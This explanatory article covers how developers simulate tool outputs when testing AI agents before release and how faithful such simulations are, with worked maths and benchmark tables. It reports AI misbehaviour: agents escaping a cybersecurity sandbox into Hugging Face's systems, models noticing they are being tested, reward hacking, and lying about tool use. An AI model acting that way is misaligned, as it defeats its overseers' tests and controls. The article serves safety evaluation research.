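# Realistic tool outputs in tests of AI agents: how tool responses are simulated, and whether the results predict misbehaviour

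## How agents are tested when the real tools cannot be used

An AI agent is a language model that operates software. It can open files, run programs, search the web and send requests to online services, and it often takes many such steps before it reports back. Developers test agents before release to learn how they are likely to misbehave, for example by deleting data they were not supposed to touch or claiming to have finished work they never did. What an agent does at each step depends on what the software returned at the step before, so a test has to supply those responses. Often the real software is too risky to give the agent, or has changed since the situation the developer wants to test. The developer then uses a substitute, such as a recording, an isolated copy of a computer, or a second language model that invents the responses. Researchers are still working out how closely the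 substitute must match the original for the test to predict what the agent will do after release.

### One coding run

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a shop's payment program has started to reject valid cards. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments, here "read the file payments.py". A program outside the model carries out the request and adds the file's contents to the conversation as text, which is the tool output. The model reads this output and calls a tool to run the project's tests, and three of the forty fail. It then queries the bank's online service about one of the rejected cards and gets an error code. Using that code, it edits the file, runs the tests again, sees all forty pass and tells the user what was wrong. A trajectory is the full record of the run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and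 tool outputs.

Nobody could have worked out those outputs from the conversation alone. The file's contents depended on a disk, and the error code depended on a database at another company. The test report depended on the code, the installed libraries and perhaps the date. Tool state is everything outside the conversation that affects a tool's output, including files, databases, accounts, the network and the clock.

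Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, a paper from Alibaba about training agents in simulated surroundings, reduce tool state to a database. Call the database *D*, the tool *func* and its arguments *α*. Every tool either reads from *D* or writes to it, and its output is

API(*func*, *α*) ≡ op(*func*)(*α*; *D*),

where op(*func*) is the read or write operation that belongs to the tool. A read looks something up and leaves *D* as it was. A write changes *D*, and every later read runs against the changed version. In the payment example the edit was a write, which is why the second test run could come out differently although the agent issued the same command twice. The database is an idealisation, since a network that drops out for a minute does not fit easily into a table. Still, it makes the tester's problem plain. To return the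 right output at step 50, one needs the starting state and the effect of every write in the 49 steps before.

### Why testers cannot simply use the real tools

A developer who wants to know how a new agent would have handled the payment job has two obvious options: rebuild the situation as it was, or run the new agent on the shop's systems as they are now. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes this choice as a dilemma.

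Rebuilding the environment of an earlier run is often infeasible. Version control can restore a shop's code from a given day, but not a bank's database, the results a search engine gave that morning, or a ten-minute network fault during the run. Web pages and users' local files change all the time, and few people keep every version.

A worse problem with live access is that an unreleased model can cause the harms the test is meant to forecast, such as leaked secrets and damaging changes, while the test is running. Developers cannot assume that earlier checks have caught the dangerous cases. In 2026, a small group inside OpenAI began using a model trained for long-running tasks and saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and added monitoring.

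### Where tool outputs can come from

Testers have five sources to choose from, and they can mix them.

The live tool's outputs are correct for the current state, but not for last month's. A tester can reduce the danger by giving the agent, or whatever sits between the agent and the tool, read-only access.

In real execution in a sandbox, the tester copies files and programs into an isolated environment and runs the agent's commands there. The payment tests would give a real result, but the query to the bank would fail because the sandbox contains no bank. The isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models.

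A recording is the stored output of an earlier tool call. It is exact when the agent being tested repeats that call in the same state, but it provides no output for actions that nobody recorded.

A hand-written program imitates the tool, typically using a small database, so that a refund at one step shows up in the balance at the next. Someone has to write a program for every tool, which limits how many a test can include. Fang and colleagues avoided this work by generating the code automatically. They gathered more than 30,000 programming interfaces, sorted them into over 1,000 domains, gave each domain a database structure, and turned the tools into Python functions that read and write those databases.

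A language model can also write the tool's output. It receives the tool call and any context the tester provides, then writes the kind of text the tool would have returned. This kind of tool simulator can answer any call, including one to a service that nobody has copied, but nothing forces its answers to agree with any actual state or with each other.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

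Besides tool outputs, a test needs tasks for the agent. Testers usually write difficult prompts or collect adversarial ones, and Williams and colleagues see three faults in this practice. The prompts may miss whole areas of use. They are deliberately unrepresentative of what people ask, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary traffic. Models can also often recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues instead take situations from real use and put a new model into them. Generating a new continuation from a recorded conversation is called resampling, and OpenAI calls its full procedure deployment simulation.

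1. The researchers start from recent conversations that people had with a model already in use, after automated removal of identifying information. They draw user messages from these conversations uniformly at random, so that common requests appear in the sample about as often as in real traffic. For each message they keep the conversation up to and including that message and throw away the rest. The part they keep is the prefix.

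2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, reads the prefix and writes the next response. It does so in an environment built to resemble the production system.

3. An automated pipeline searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet put on the list.

4. For each kind of misbehaviour on the list, the researchers fix a grading prompt, and a separate model applies it to every response. In the main study the grader was GPT-5 Thinking and the list had 20 categories, from disallowed sexual content to "lying about tools", which covers misstated tool outputs and invented results. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast. If it flags 30 in 100,000, the forecast for that category is 30 per 100,000 responses after release.

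5. Once the model is out, the researchers apply the same grading prompts to its real traffic. They check whether an important kind of misbehaviour turned up that the list had missed, whether each rate moved in the direction forecast, and how close the forecast came to the actual number.

The fixed grading prompts matter because, if the researchers rewrote them between the forecast and the check, a gap between the two numbers could come from the grader instead of the model.

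Let *Y* be the model whose deployment supplied the conversations, *D<sub>Y</sub>* the distribution of prefixes *h* drawn from that deployment, and *X* the candidate model. (This *D* is unrelated to the database above.) The paper writes *X* → *Y* for the set of simulated conversations produced by drawing *h* from *D<sub>Y</sub>* and letting *X* write the next response. The arrow runs from the model that writes the response to the model whose deployment supplied the prefixes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's plain-language account, gives the example 5.1 → 5, in which GPT-5.1 continues conversations from the deployment of GPT-5. For a category of misbehaviour *c*, the forecast is *r<sub>c</sub>*(*X* → *Y*), the rate in the simulated conversations. It is meant to match *r<sub>c</sub>*(*X*), the rate after *X* goes into use.

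In the 5.4 → 5.4 comparison, GPT-5.4 continues conversations from its own deployment. The model and the source of the conversations are the same as in real use, so if the misbehaviour rate differs by more than chance, the test environment is the likely cause. This comparison is the main way to measure how much an unrealistic environment distorts a forecast.

The procedure simulates only one response, so it doesn't capture how the user would react to what the new model wrote. OpenAI kept to a single response after preliminary experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement. The main study used data only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. It excluded business accounts, traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with file attachments, so its forecasts apply best to the remaining traffic.

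### From one reply to hundreds of tool calls

This procedure needs no tool outputs for plain chat. For example, when a user asks for advice on a letter to a landlord, the prefix contains everything the model would have seen in real use. The candidate writes its reply, and the grader reads it.

According to Williams and colleagues, a typical coding trajectory can contain hundreds of tool calls between the user's message and the agent's final report, and many of these calls depend on tool state or change it. The agent being tested waits for an output after its first call, and the test cannot continue until something provides one.

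Recordings of the original run can supply some of the tool outputs. In the payment example, the older model first opened payments.py, and if the candidate does the same, the tester can return the stored contents. But the candidate may instead open the server's log, which the older model never looked at. Or it may edit payments.py differently and then run the tests, and the stored test report would then describe code that does not exist in the new run. From that point on, the correct outputs depend on what the candidate has done, and an error in one of them can make the rest of the run differ from what would have happened with the real tools. To handle this, OpenAI uses a tool simulator that can consult the original run, a copy of the code and other evidence.

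### Automated audits and evaluation awareness

Replay is poor at finding rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a sample of one million, and OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. To look for such failures, testers invent situations that might provoke them, and they increasingly use a language model to do this.

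*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit that uses three models. The auditor makes up a scenario, plays the user, defines the tools and writes every tool output. The target is the model under test. The judge reads the transcript and scores how far the behaviour in question appeared. Petri, a leading program for such audits, scores behaviour from 1 to 10 by default. Each Petri audit starts from a seed instruction that specifies what sort of audit to run, and the auditor then builds the scenario over several turns. If the seed concerned cheating on impossible coding tasks, the auditor might play an engineer with a deadline, make up a repository, and write a failing test report whenever the target ran the tests. The auditor can normally also roll the conversation back and try another approach, though *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time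 Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports experiments with that feature switched off to keep measurement simple.

Because the auditor searches for problems, the share of audits that find them does not estimate how often they occur in use. OpenAI takes this view of its own auditing agents, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on the company's methods. The report says the agents' findings depend on the auditors' techniques, access and resources, and do not show how frequent a problem is in real work.

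In both audits and replays, a model may recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, and may behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) puts it under the same heading as external validity, which is whether a test result holds outside the test. In a replay, the user's words and the conversation history are real, so an agent that notices something false will most likely notice it in the tool outputs that follow the cut. In an audit, the auditor has also invented the user, the files and the history, so any of these can reveal the test too.

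## What it means for a simulated tool output to be faithful, and how it is measured

People use the word "realistic" for at least three properties of a simulated tool output, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on another. When a candidate model asks for a server's log and a simulator invents one, a tester may want to know whether the real server would have returned the same log, whether anyone could tell the run from a real one, or whether the model misbehaves as often in such runs as it will after release.

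### Three notions of fidelity

Output fidelity is how closely a simulated output matches what the real tool would have returned in the same state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments used to train and test agents, gives a notation that makes this definition precise. The environment has a state *s* that the agent never sees directly. When the agent takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation *o* with probability *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*). For a tool call, *a* is the call, *s* is the tool state and *o* is the output. A tool simulator replaces *O* with its own distribution, and output fidelity is how close the two distributions are for the same *s* and *a*. The simulator must also reproduce changes of state correctly, so that a deleted file is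 missing from the next listing.

Indistinguishability is how hard it is for a judge to tell a simulated trajectory from a real one. It applies to the whole trajectory, including the user's messages and the agent's prose as well as the tool outputs. It also depends on the judge, which is usually another language model and sees only the text, not the true state of the tools.

Predictive fidelity is how closely the rate of a behaviour in the test matches its rate in deployment. For a replay, this means comparing the forecast *r<sub>c</sub>*(*X* → *Y*) with the later rate *r<sub>c</sub>*(*X*). Williams and colleagues mostly express the gap as a factor, max(*r*<sub>1</sub>/*r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sub>1</sub>), so if the true rate is 20 per 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 are both off by a factor of two. They estimate the rate from *K* flagged responses out of *N* as (*K* + ½)/(*N*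 + 1), which keeps the factor finite when the grader flags none. A factor suits rare failures better than a difference does. If the forecast is 1 per 100,000 and the actual rate is 30, the difference is only 0.029 percentage points, but the developer faces 30 times as many incidents as forecast.

The three notions agree under ideal conditions. If the same model continues the same prefixes in both settings, and every simulated output has exactly the right distribution given everything before it, then simulated and real runs have the same distribution. No judge can then tell them apart better than chance, and every behaviour occurs at the right rate. The reverse does not hold, because a behaviour can occur at the right rate in simulated runs that a judge can detect, and simulated runs can fool a judge even when their outputs are incorrect.

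### Where the three come apart

In the payment example, the agent might list the project directory. The real directory holds payments.py, a folder of tests and a file with the bank's access key. The simulator returns payments.py, the tests and a README. Thousands of real projects look like that, so a judge would accept the listing even though it doesn't match the real directory. The agent cannot leak a key it does not know about. If the simulator always left such files out, a test of how agents handle credentials would underestimate how often they leak them.

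Suppose the simulator omits key files in some runs and invents them in others, but includes them in about the right share of runs overall. The overall rate of leaks may still be correct even though many individual listings are wrong. That can be enough for a tester who wants a rate across all shops, but one who wants to know what the agent would have done in this particular shop needs the correct listing.

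Conversely, a tool output can be correct in an obviously artificial scenario. A sandbox that really executes the agent's commands returns exact results, but the request that started the run may read like an exam question. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify trajectories from six groups of conventional evaluations, including agentic coding tests, and it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of each group as evaluations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious format cues that perfect tool outputs would not have removed, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py.

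A crude mock can also give the right misbehaviour rate. Any judge would immediately spot a mock that answers every tool call with "OK". But it would still give the correct rate at which an agent tells the user that the tests passed without having run them, as long as the agent's decision to skip the tests doesn't depend on what earlier tools returned. The same mock would be useless for studying how the agent reacts to a failing test, because it never returns one.

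Rates can also match by chance. Williams and colleagues note that errors from the test environment and errors from using an older model's conversations can partly cancel out. A matching rate is therefore good evidence about that behaviour in that model, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

Finally, some real tools answer the same call differently each time. For example, a search engine may reorder its results, or a busy service may drop a request. Testers rarely know what causes the variation, but they can aim for the right distribution of outputs given what they do know. A single simulated output is then often neither right nor wrong on its own.

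Suppose a service times out at random on 2% of calls. A simulator that always returns the most likely output is right on 98% of calls but never produces a timeout. A real run with 100 such calls has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>) of containing at least one. The missing timeouts could matter a good deal for a safety test, because unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, according to Williams and colleagues.

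### Comparing outputs with the real tool

The most direct way to check output fidelity is to take a tool call from a recorded run, hide its output, have the simulator write a new one, and compare the two. The tester can check for an exact match, count the words the outputs have in common, or ask another model whether they carry the same information.

Word counts give every word equal weight, although a few words carry most of the meaning. Two test reports can mean the same thing even if every timestamp differs, while changing only "40 passed" to "39 passed" changes the result. A judge that compares meaning handles this better, but it still has only one recorded output to compare with, which is a problem for tools whose outputs vary. In the timeout example, the simulator that never times out matches the record on 98% of calls. A simulator with the correct 2% timeout rate is more faithful but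 matches on only about 96%, because its timeouts rarely fall on the same calls as the recorded ones. Where it is safe to repeat a call, a tester can run the real tool several times and use the similarity between its outputs as the standard.

This check also doesn't cover the calls that only the candidate model makes, where the simulator has to invent the most. A simulator that can read the original run, like OpenAI's, can copy the answer to any repeated call, so a high score on those calls shows very little about how well it invents outputs.

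A tester can instead check the simulator's predicted state. If the simulator is a hand-written program, the tester sends the same sequence of calls to it and to the real tool, then compares their databases entry by entry. A language model acting as a simulator may keep no database, so the tester has to infer its state from further queries, such as a request for the balance after a refund or for a directory listing after a deletion. Checking state catches errors that text similarity can miss, such as a listing that looks fine but still contains the deleted file.

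State checks need a known starting state, and they cover only the parts of the state that someone thought to query. They also ignore the form of the output. A simulator may record a refund correctly but report it in one sentence, where the real service would have returned forty lines of structured data. Similarly, a simulated bank can update every balance correctly without resembling a real bank. Li and colleagues treat correctness and fidelity as separate qualities of an environment, and find that several frameworks exist for evaluating correctness, while the evaluation of fidelity remains under-researched.

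Both checks require something real to compare with, which an automated audit usually lacks. Testers therefore ask whether the transcript as a whole looks real.

### Stated awareness and single ratings

One source of evidence is the agent's own reasoning, which a second model reads to flag any remark that the situation is probably a test. Such a remark is good evidence that the agent noticed something, but its absence proves little. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* treats the rate of unprompted remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and an agent's ability to identify the test when asked as probably closer to an upper bound.

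The gap between the two can be large. Williams and colleagues included tests of reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task properly. When prompted, their detector labelled all of these runs as evaluations, but the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 1.2% of them.

Testers can also lower the rate at which a model says it is being tested without making the test hard to recognise. In one experiment in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, this rate fell from 19% to under 1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 after the auditor had repeatedly revised its actions to look more realistic. When Opus 4.7 was then shown an audit next to a real transcript, it still picked out the audit 89% of the time. The measured rate also depends on how much of the model's reasoning testers can read. In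 that paper, Sonnet 4.6's transcripts always contained readable reasoning, Opus 4.8's contained summaries, and GPT-5.5's sometimes contained neither.

Another approach is to ask a judge how real the finished transcript looks. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, used a scale from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). When they checked the judge on real transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated genuine coding sessions as tests. A low rating for a simulated run could therefore reflect a flaw in the simulation or the judge's tendency to mistake real sessions for tests.

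OpenAI's detector made the same kind of mistake, classifying 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations. Williams and colleagues found that these were largely conversations in which users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. The detector classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as evaluations. Without the rate for real conversations, a tester might have attributed that 5.12% to a defect in the simulation.

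The ratings in the Anthropic study also clustered around a few values, with large gaps between them. This makes them hard to use for improving a simulator, because a modest improvement may not change the rating.

### Realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues preferred a paired comparison for these reasons. The judge sees one transcript from a test and one from deployment, and picks the one that looks more realistic. The researchers repeat this with different deployment transcripts. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript, so 50% means that test and deployment transcripts look equally realistic to the judge.

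Pairing removes much of the calibration problem. A judge that rates every transcript as suspicious must still pick the more suspicious of the two, and only that choice counts. Pairing also gives a finer-grained result, because one audit judged against 25 real transcripts can score anything from 0 to 25 wins. Kissane and colleagues also tried hiding one test among many real transcripts, but gave this up because long coding sessions overflowed the judge's context window and the judge seemed to pick whichever transcript stood out, for example because it was longer than the others.

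Comparing transcripts in pairs still leaves some bias, because the two transcripts usually concern different tasks. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to rank harmful requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. An audit about a harmful request could therefore have a win rate well below 50% even if every word in it were genuine. A fairer target would be the win rate of real transcripts of the same kind. Williams and colleagues reduce the problem by giving the judge two continuations of the same conversation, one real and one simulated, in random order.

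The result also depends heavily on the judge's skill. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* used each target model as its own judge. With the same method for making audits realistic, the win rate was 83% for Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 11% for the much stronger Opus 4.7. Most of that difference probably comes from the judging, since Kissane and colleagues found in a small experiment that performance varied greatly between judges, but changing the target had no notable effect. Haiku 4.5 could partly separate audits from real interactions but had them the wrong way round, so its 83% doesn't mean that the audits were more realistic than real interactions.

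Repeated selection against the same comparisons inflates the win rate further. In the same paper, the researchers ran several versions of an audit on Sonnet 4.6 and kept the most realistic. The chosen versions had a win rate of about 26% on the comparisons used to choose them, but about 18% on comparisons held back from the choice. The researchers had checked their judge of stated awareness against human labels on 65 transcripts, but they had no such check for the win rate, which they list as a limitation.

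### From a win rate to a misbehaviour rate

Developers care about win rates mainly because a simulation that no one can tell from the real thing should give the right misbehaviour rates, but the mathematics only partly supports this inference.

Let *P* be the probability distribution of real trajectories and *Q* that of simulated ones. For any set *A* of trajectories, *P*(*A*) is the chance that a real run belongs to *A*. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap in probability that any set can show:

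*d* = max<sub>*A*</sub> |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

The value of *d* is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no trajectory can occur in both. For a single call in the timeout example, *d* is 0.02, because the real service times out on 2% of calls and the simulator never does. For a run of 100 calls, *d* is about 0.87.

Now let *B* be the set of trajectories that a grader flags for some misbehaviour. The real rate is *P*(*B*) and the simulated rate is *Q*(*B*). Since *B* is one of the sets *A* in the definition,

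|*P*(*B*) − *Q*(*B*)| ≤ *d*.

This holds for every behaviour the grader could look for. If *d* were 0.01, the simulation could add at most one percentage point of error to any forecast.

Nobody can calculate *d* directly for long transcripts, but a judge's results put a limit on it. Suppose the judge scores each transcript on how simulated it looks and calls it simulated if the score reaches a threshold. Let *x* be the share of real runs that the judge calls simulated, and *y* the share of simulated runs that it calls simulated. As the threshold drops, the point (*x*, *y*) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

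The area under this curve, the AUROC, has a second meaning that connects it to paired comparisons. If *T*<sub>1</sub> is the score of a random simulated run and *T*<sub>0</sub> that of a random real one, then

AUROC = Pr(*T*<sub>1</sub> > *T*<sub>0</sub>) + ½ Pr(*T*<sub>1</sub> = *T*<sub>0</sub>).

This form of AUROC appears in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper about models that rank stocks. AUROC is the chance that the judge orders a random pair correctly, with ties counting half. The realism win rate *w* is the share of pairs that the judge gets wrong, so AUROC = 1 − *w*.

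Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, set out a ceiling on this area. The transcripts above any threshold form a set, so the definition of *d* applies to them and *y* − *x* cannot exceed *d*. The ROC curve must therefore stay on or below the line *y* = *x* + *d*. Inside a square with sides of length 1, that line starts at height *d* on the left edge and meets the top edge at *x* = 1 − *d*. The part of the square above it is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − *d*, and its area is (1 − *d*)²/2. Hence

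AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − *d*)²/2 = ½ + *d* − *d*²/2.

Putting 1 − *w* in place of the AUROC gives *w* ≥ (1 − *d*)²/2, and solving for *d* gives

*d* ≥ 1 − √(2*w*).

A judge that compares the two transcripts directly has the same limit as one that scores each separately. Its best strategy is to compute the ratio of each transcript's probability under *Q* to its probability under *P* and compare the two ratios, but each ratio is a score for a single transcript.

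In OpenAI's coding experiment, a tool simulator without extra evidence about the original run had a win rate of 11.6%. Doubling that gives 0.232, whose square root is about 0.48, so *d* was at least 0.52. With all the extra evidence, the win rate was 49.5%, so *d* was at least 0.005. For win rates above 50%, 1 − *w* replaces *w*, because reversing the judge's answers would turn a win rate of *w* into 1 − *w*. Haiku 4.5's win rate of 83% therefore implies a *d* of at least 0.42, which is evidence of a sizeable difference between the audits and the real transcripts.

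These are all lower bounds on how much the two sets of runs differ, but a forecaster needs an upper bound. A judge that guesses at random produces a win rate of 50% and a bound of zero, even if the simulator returns gibberish. A low win rate proves that the runs differ, but a rate near 50% shows only that one judge failed to find a difference, and how reassuring that is depends on how good the judge is. OpenAI's judge did well against the plain simulator, so it could spot crude errors. A tester could learn more by planting subtle errors at a known frequency and counting how many the judge catches.

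The distance *d* also covers every difference between the transcripts, not just those in the tool outputs. Williams and colleagues compared real runs by GPT-5.4 with simulated runs by GPT-5.5, so the judge could have used differences in how the two models write or work. The figure of 0.52 therefore doesn't measure tool-output error alone, and *d* might have been above zero even with a perfect tool simulator. In an audit, *d* also includes differences due to the invented user and scenario. To isolate the tool outputs, a tester would have to use the same model and the same prefixes for the real and simulated runs. The bound applies only to text the judge could see. If a grader reads the agent's private reasoning but the judge does not, the misbehaviour rate depends on evidence that the judge's win rate leaves out.

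A particular forecast can still be right when *d* is large. The mock that always answers "OK" has a *d* close to 1 but can give the right rate for one behaviour. A simulator that formats every date wrongly would be easy to recognise, but the error might not affect how often the agent lies.

An upper bound is possible in principle if one starts from the individual outputs. Suppose the same model runs in both settings, and each simulated output, given everything before it, is within a total variation distance *ε* of the real one. One can then pair real and simulated runs so that each call returns the same output in both with probability at least 1 − *ε*, as long as the runs have agreed up to that point. Over *n* calls,

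*d* ≤ 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *ε* = 0.001 and 200 calls, *d* could still be as high as 0.18. Coding runs can contain hundreds of calls, so even very good outputs give only a weak guarantee about the whole run.

Small differences can also add up across many outputs, which helps the tester. Chakraborty and colleagues show that when two sources differ slightly, the distance between collections of independent samples from them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. If the distance between single texts is *d* = 0.1, even the best judge of single texts has an AUROC of only about 0.6, but a judge given enough texts from one source can identify it almost every time. For example, if a simulator puts the same invented surname in every log file, a judge would notice the repetition only by comparing many logs, and one that sees a single pair at a time will miss it. The agent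 under test also sees only one run, so the repeated surname may not affect its behaviour.

### Why parity says little about rare behaviour

Many failures that developers want to forecast are rare. In about 35 of every 100,000 responses after its release, GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. If a tool simulator were perfect except on 35 runs in 100,000, where a wrong output replaced the one that would have led to this behaviour, the forecast would be zero even though *d* would be only 0.00035.

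By the formula above, even a perfect judge could then identify the real run in at most 50.035% of pairs. To reach that figure, it would have to recognise every faulty simulated run as impossible in reality, and also recognise every real run containing the behaviour that the simulation lacks. If the faulty runs look like ordinary real ones, the judge can be certain only when the real run contains that behaviour, which happens in 35 pairs out of 100,000. It has to guess in the rest, so it identifies the real run in about 50.018% of pairs.

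No practical experiment could detect this. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.25/*n*) for *n* independent pairs. Williams and colleagues used roughly 120,000 coding trajectories but do not state how many pairs the judge compared. If each trajectory supplied one pair, the standard error would be 0.14 percentage points, about four times the largest possible signal of 0.035 percentage points. For that signal to equal two standard errors, the experiment would need around 8 million pairs and a perfect judge.

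The 49.5% result leaves even more room for error. Even if *d* were exactly 0.005, the smallest value consistent with that result, a misbehaviour rate could be wrong by 500 per 100,000. In OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT traffic, the most common of the 20 tracked categories was fabricated facts, at 322 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The coding runs came from different traffic, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale. Still, any behaviour that rare could be absent from a simulation without pushing *d* above 0.005.

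Counting the behaviour works much better than the paired test. At 35 cases per 100,000 runs, a grader should find about 42 in 120,000 real runs and none in the faulty simulation, a difference far larger than chance would produce. The count excludes ordinary runs, whereas in the paired test the guesses on those runs obscure the few informative pairs. OpenAI's 5.4 → 5.4 comparison applies this kind of count to a model's own deployment, and Williams and colleagues call the resulting gap environment fidelity error. It measures predictive fidelity directly, but only for behaviours already named and a model already in use. For a candidate model, the tester has to assume that a simulator that was accurate for the old model's tool calls will also be accurate for the new one's.

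## How simulated tool outputs go wrong

A tool simulator has to answer every call the agent makes, including calls about files, accounts and servers it has no information about. In those cases, it can only invent something that fits the conversation. Even when it has all the facts, it can leave out an earlier change or produce tidier output than the real tool would. Recordings and hand-written programs also go wrong, often without any visible sign.

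### Hidden state and unrecorded actions

Suppose the agent in the payment example calls `read_file("config/bank.yaml")`. Nobody opened this file in the original run, so the simulator doesn't have its contents. The real file contains the bank's address and a colleague's comment, "live account, never run tests against this". The simulator returns a plausible address but no comment, so the test can't show whether the agent would have read the warning and run the tests anyway. The simulator can also leave out permissions, database contents and other people's actions. Stored logs or a copy of the code can fill some of these gaps, but they contain little information about systems outside the shop.

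A recording stops applying once the candidate acts differently from the older model. Suppose the stored output of `run_tests()` is "40 passed", but the candidate's edit has broken two tests. If a lookup by command still returns the stored output, the candidate tells the user that all the tests pass, with no way of knowing that this is false.

Candidates can leave the recorded path quickly. If a candidate has an independent 95% chance of repeating the older model's choice at each step, only about 8% of runs are still on the path after 50 calls. Candidates also leave the path wherever they behave differently from the older model, which is where a developer most wants to test them.

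### Contradictions and lost writes

Simulated outputs can each look plausible but contradict one another. For example, an agent calls `list_files("logs/")` and sees app.log, but ten calls later `read_file("logs/app.log")` returns "No such file". On a real server, this would suggest that another program or person had deleted the log. A careful agent might spend the next twenty calls trying to find out who or what deleted it, and the run would then be about the simulator's error.

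Lost writes can do more damage. Suppose the agent calls `refund(order=8841, amount=40)` and the simulator returns "Refund issued". The agent checks with `get_order(8841)`, but the simulator uses an earlier description of the order and returns "refunded: 0". The agent reasonably concludes that the first attempt failed and issues the refund again. A grader reading the transcript may flag a duplicate payment, even though the simulator's inconsistent output caused it.

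*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of earlier changes "state drift" and attributes it to the simulator's lack of persistent memory. Without a database, a language model has to work out the current state from the conversation at every call. The benchmark tests one call at a time to measure how well models do when they don't have to remember anything.

### Predicting the effect of a single call

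The benchmark's test items come from 191 programmed environments, such as a system that manages mutual funds and one that handles logins. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini made up to 30 tool calls in each environment. A Python program executed every call and recorded its output and the state before and after it.

For each test item, the model under test receives the recorded state *s*, the tool call *a* and the source code of the tool. It must write the tool's output *ô* and a list Δ̂ of the additions, modifications and deletions that the call makes. A program then applies this list to the old state:

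*ŝ*′ = Apply(*s*, Δ̂).

The benchmark scores the output and the new state separately. Feedback match requires *ô* to equal the recorded output character for character, and config match requires *ŝ*′ to equal the recorded new state. Every item starts from a correct state, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. These conditions are easier than those in an audit or a replay, where the simulator rarely has the complete state or the tool's source code.

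Liu and colleagues tested seven models, with reasoning switched off, on 400 calls selected from 167 of the environments. Of these calls, 20 fail with an error, 80 succeed without changing anything and 300 change the state. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Model | Output, state unchanged | New state, state unchanged | Output, state changed | New state, state changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
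| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 100 | 68.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 83 | 100 | 64.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 100 | 75.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78 | 100 | 72.7 | 22.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 99 | 12.0 | 17.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 | 99 | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| GLM-5 | 77 | 100 | 81.7 | 21.3 |

The near-perfect scores on calls that don't change the state are weak evidence of accurate simulation, because a simulator that never changed anything would score 100% on them. On calls that do change the state, every model got the new state right less than a quarter of the time. Switching reasoning on hardly helped. With it on, scores on these calls ranged from 19.0% to 24.7%.

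Accuracy depended heavily on how many changes a call made. In a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes, the models predicted the new state correctly for 53–81% of calls that made one change, 22–39% of those that made two and 1–6% of those that made five. Liu and colleagues call this drop the state-change cliff. At seven changes, however, the scores rose again to 6–24%. In the original 400 calls, the researchers traced a similar recovery to repetitive operations, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, which are easier to predict than five unrelated changes because the model only has to repeat one pattern.

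One such call checks a one-time login code and must update five fields, including the time of the check. Qwen predicted changes to all five fields, but its time was off by about 34 seconds. Five other models missed the time and one other field, and GPT-5.4 predicted no changes at all. Yet every model except GPT-5.4 wrote exactly the right output. An agent reading that output would see no sign of an error until it queried one of the missing fields.

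Correct outputs often came with wrong predictions of the tool's new state. On calls with five state changes, GLM-5 wrote the correct output 90% of the time but predicted the correct new state 2% of the time. A tester who compares only the immediate outputs would rate it a good simulator.

Models had particular trouble with side effects. When someone returns a piece of equipment, the tool updates four fields and adds a record to a log. DeepSeek left out the log record and one of the fields, although its output was correct. Among failures on calls with three or more changes, the researchers found that models left out newly created items in 68–79% of the cases that required them. Such omissions could ruin a test of whether an agent deletes records of its own actions, because the simulated log might contain none to delete.

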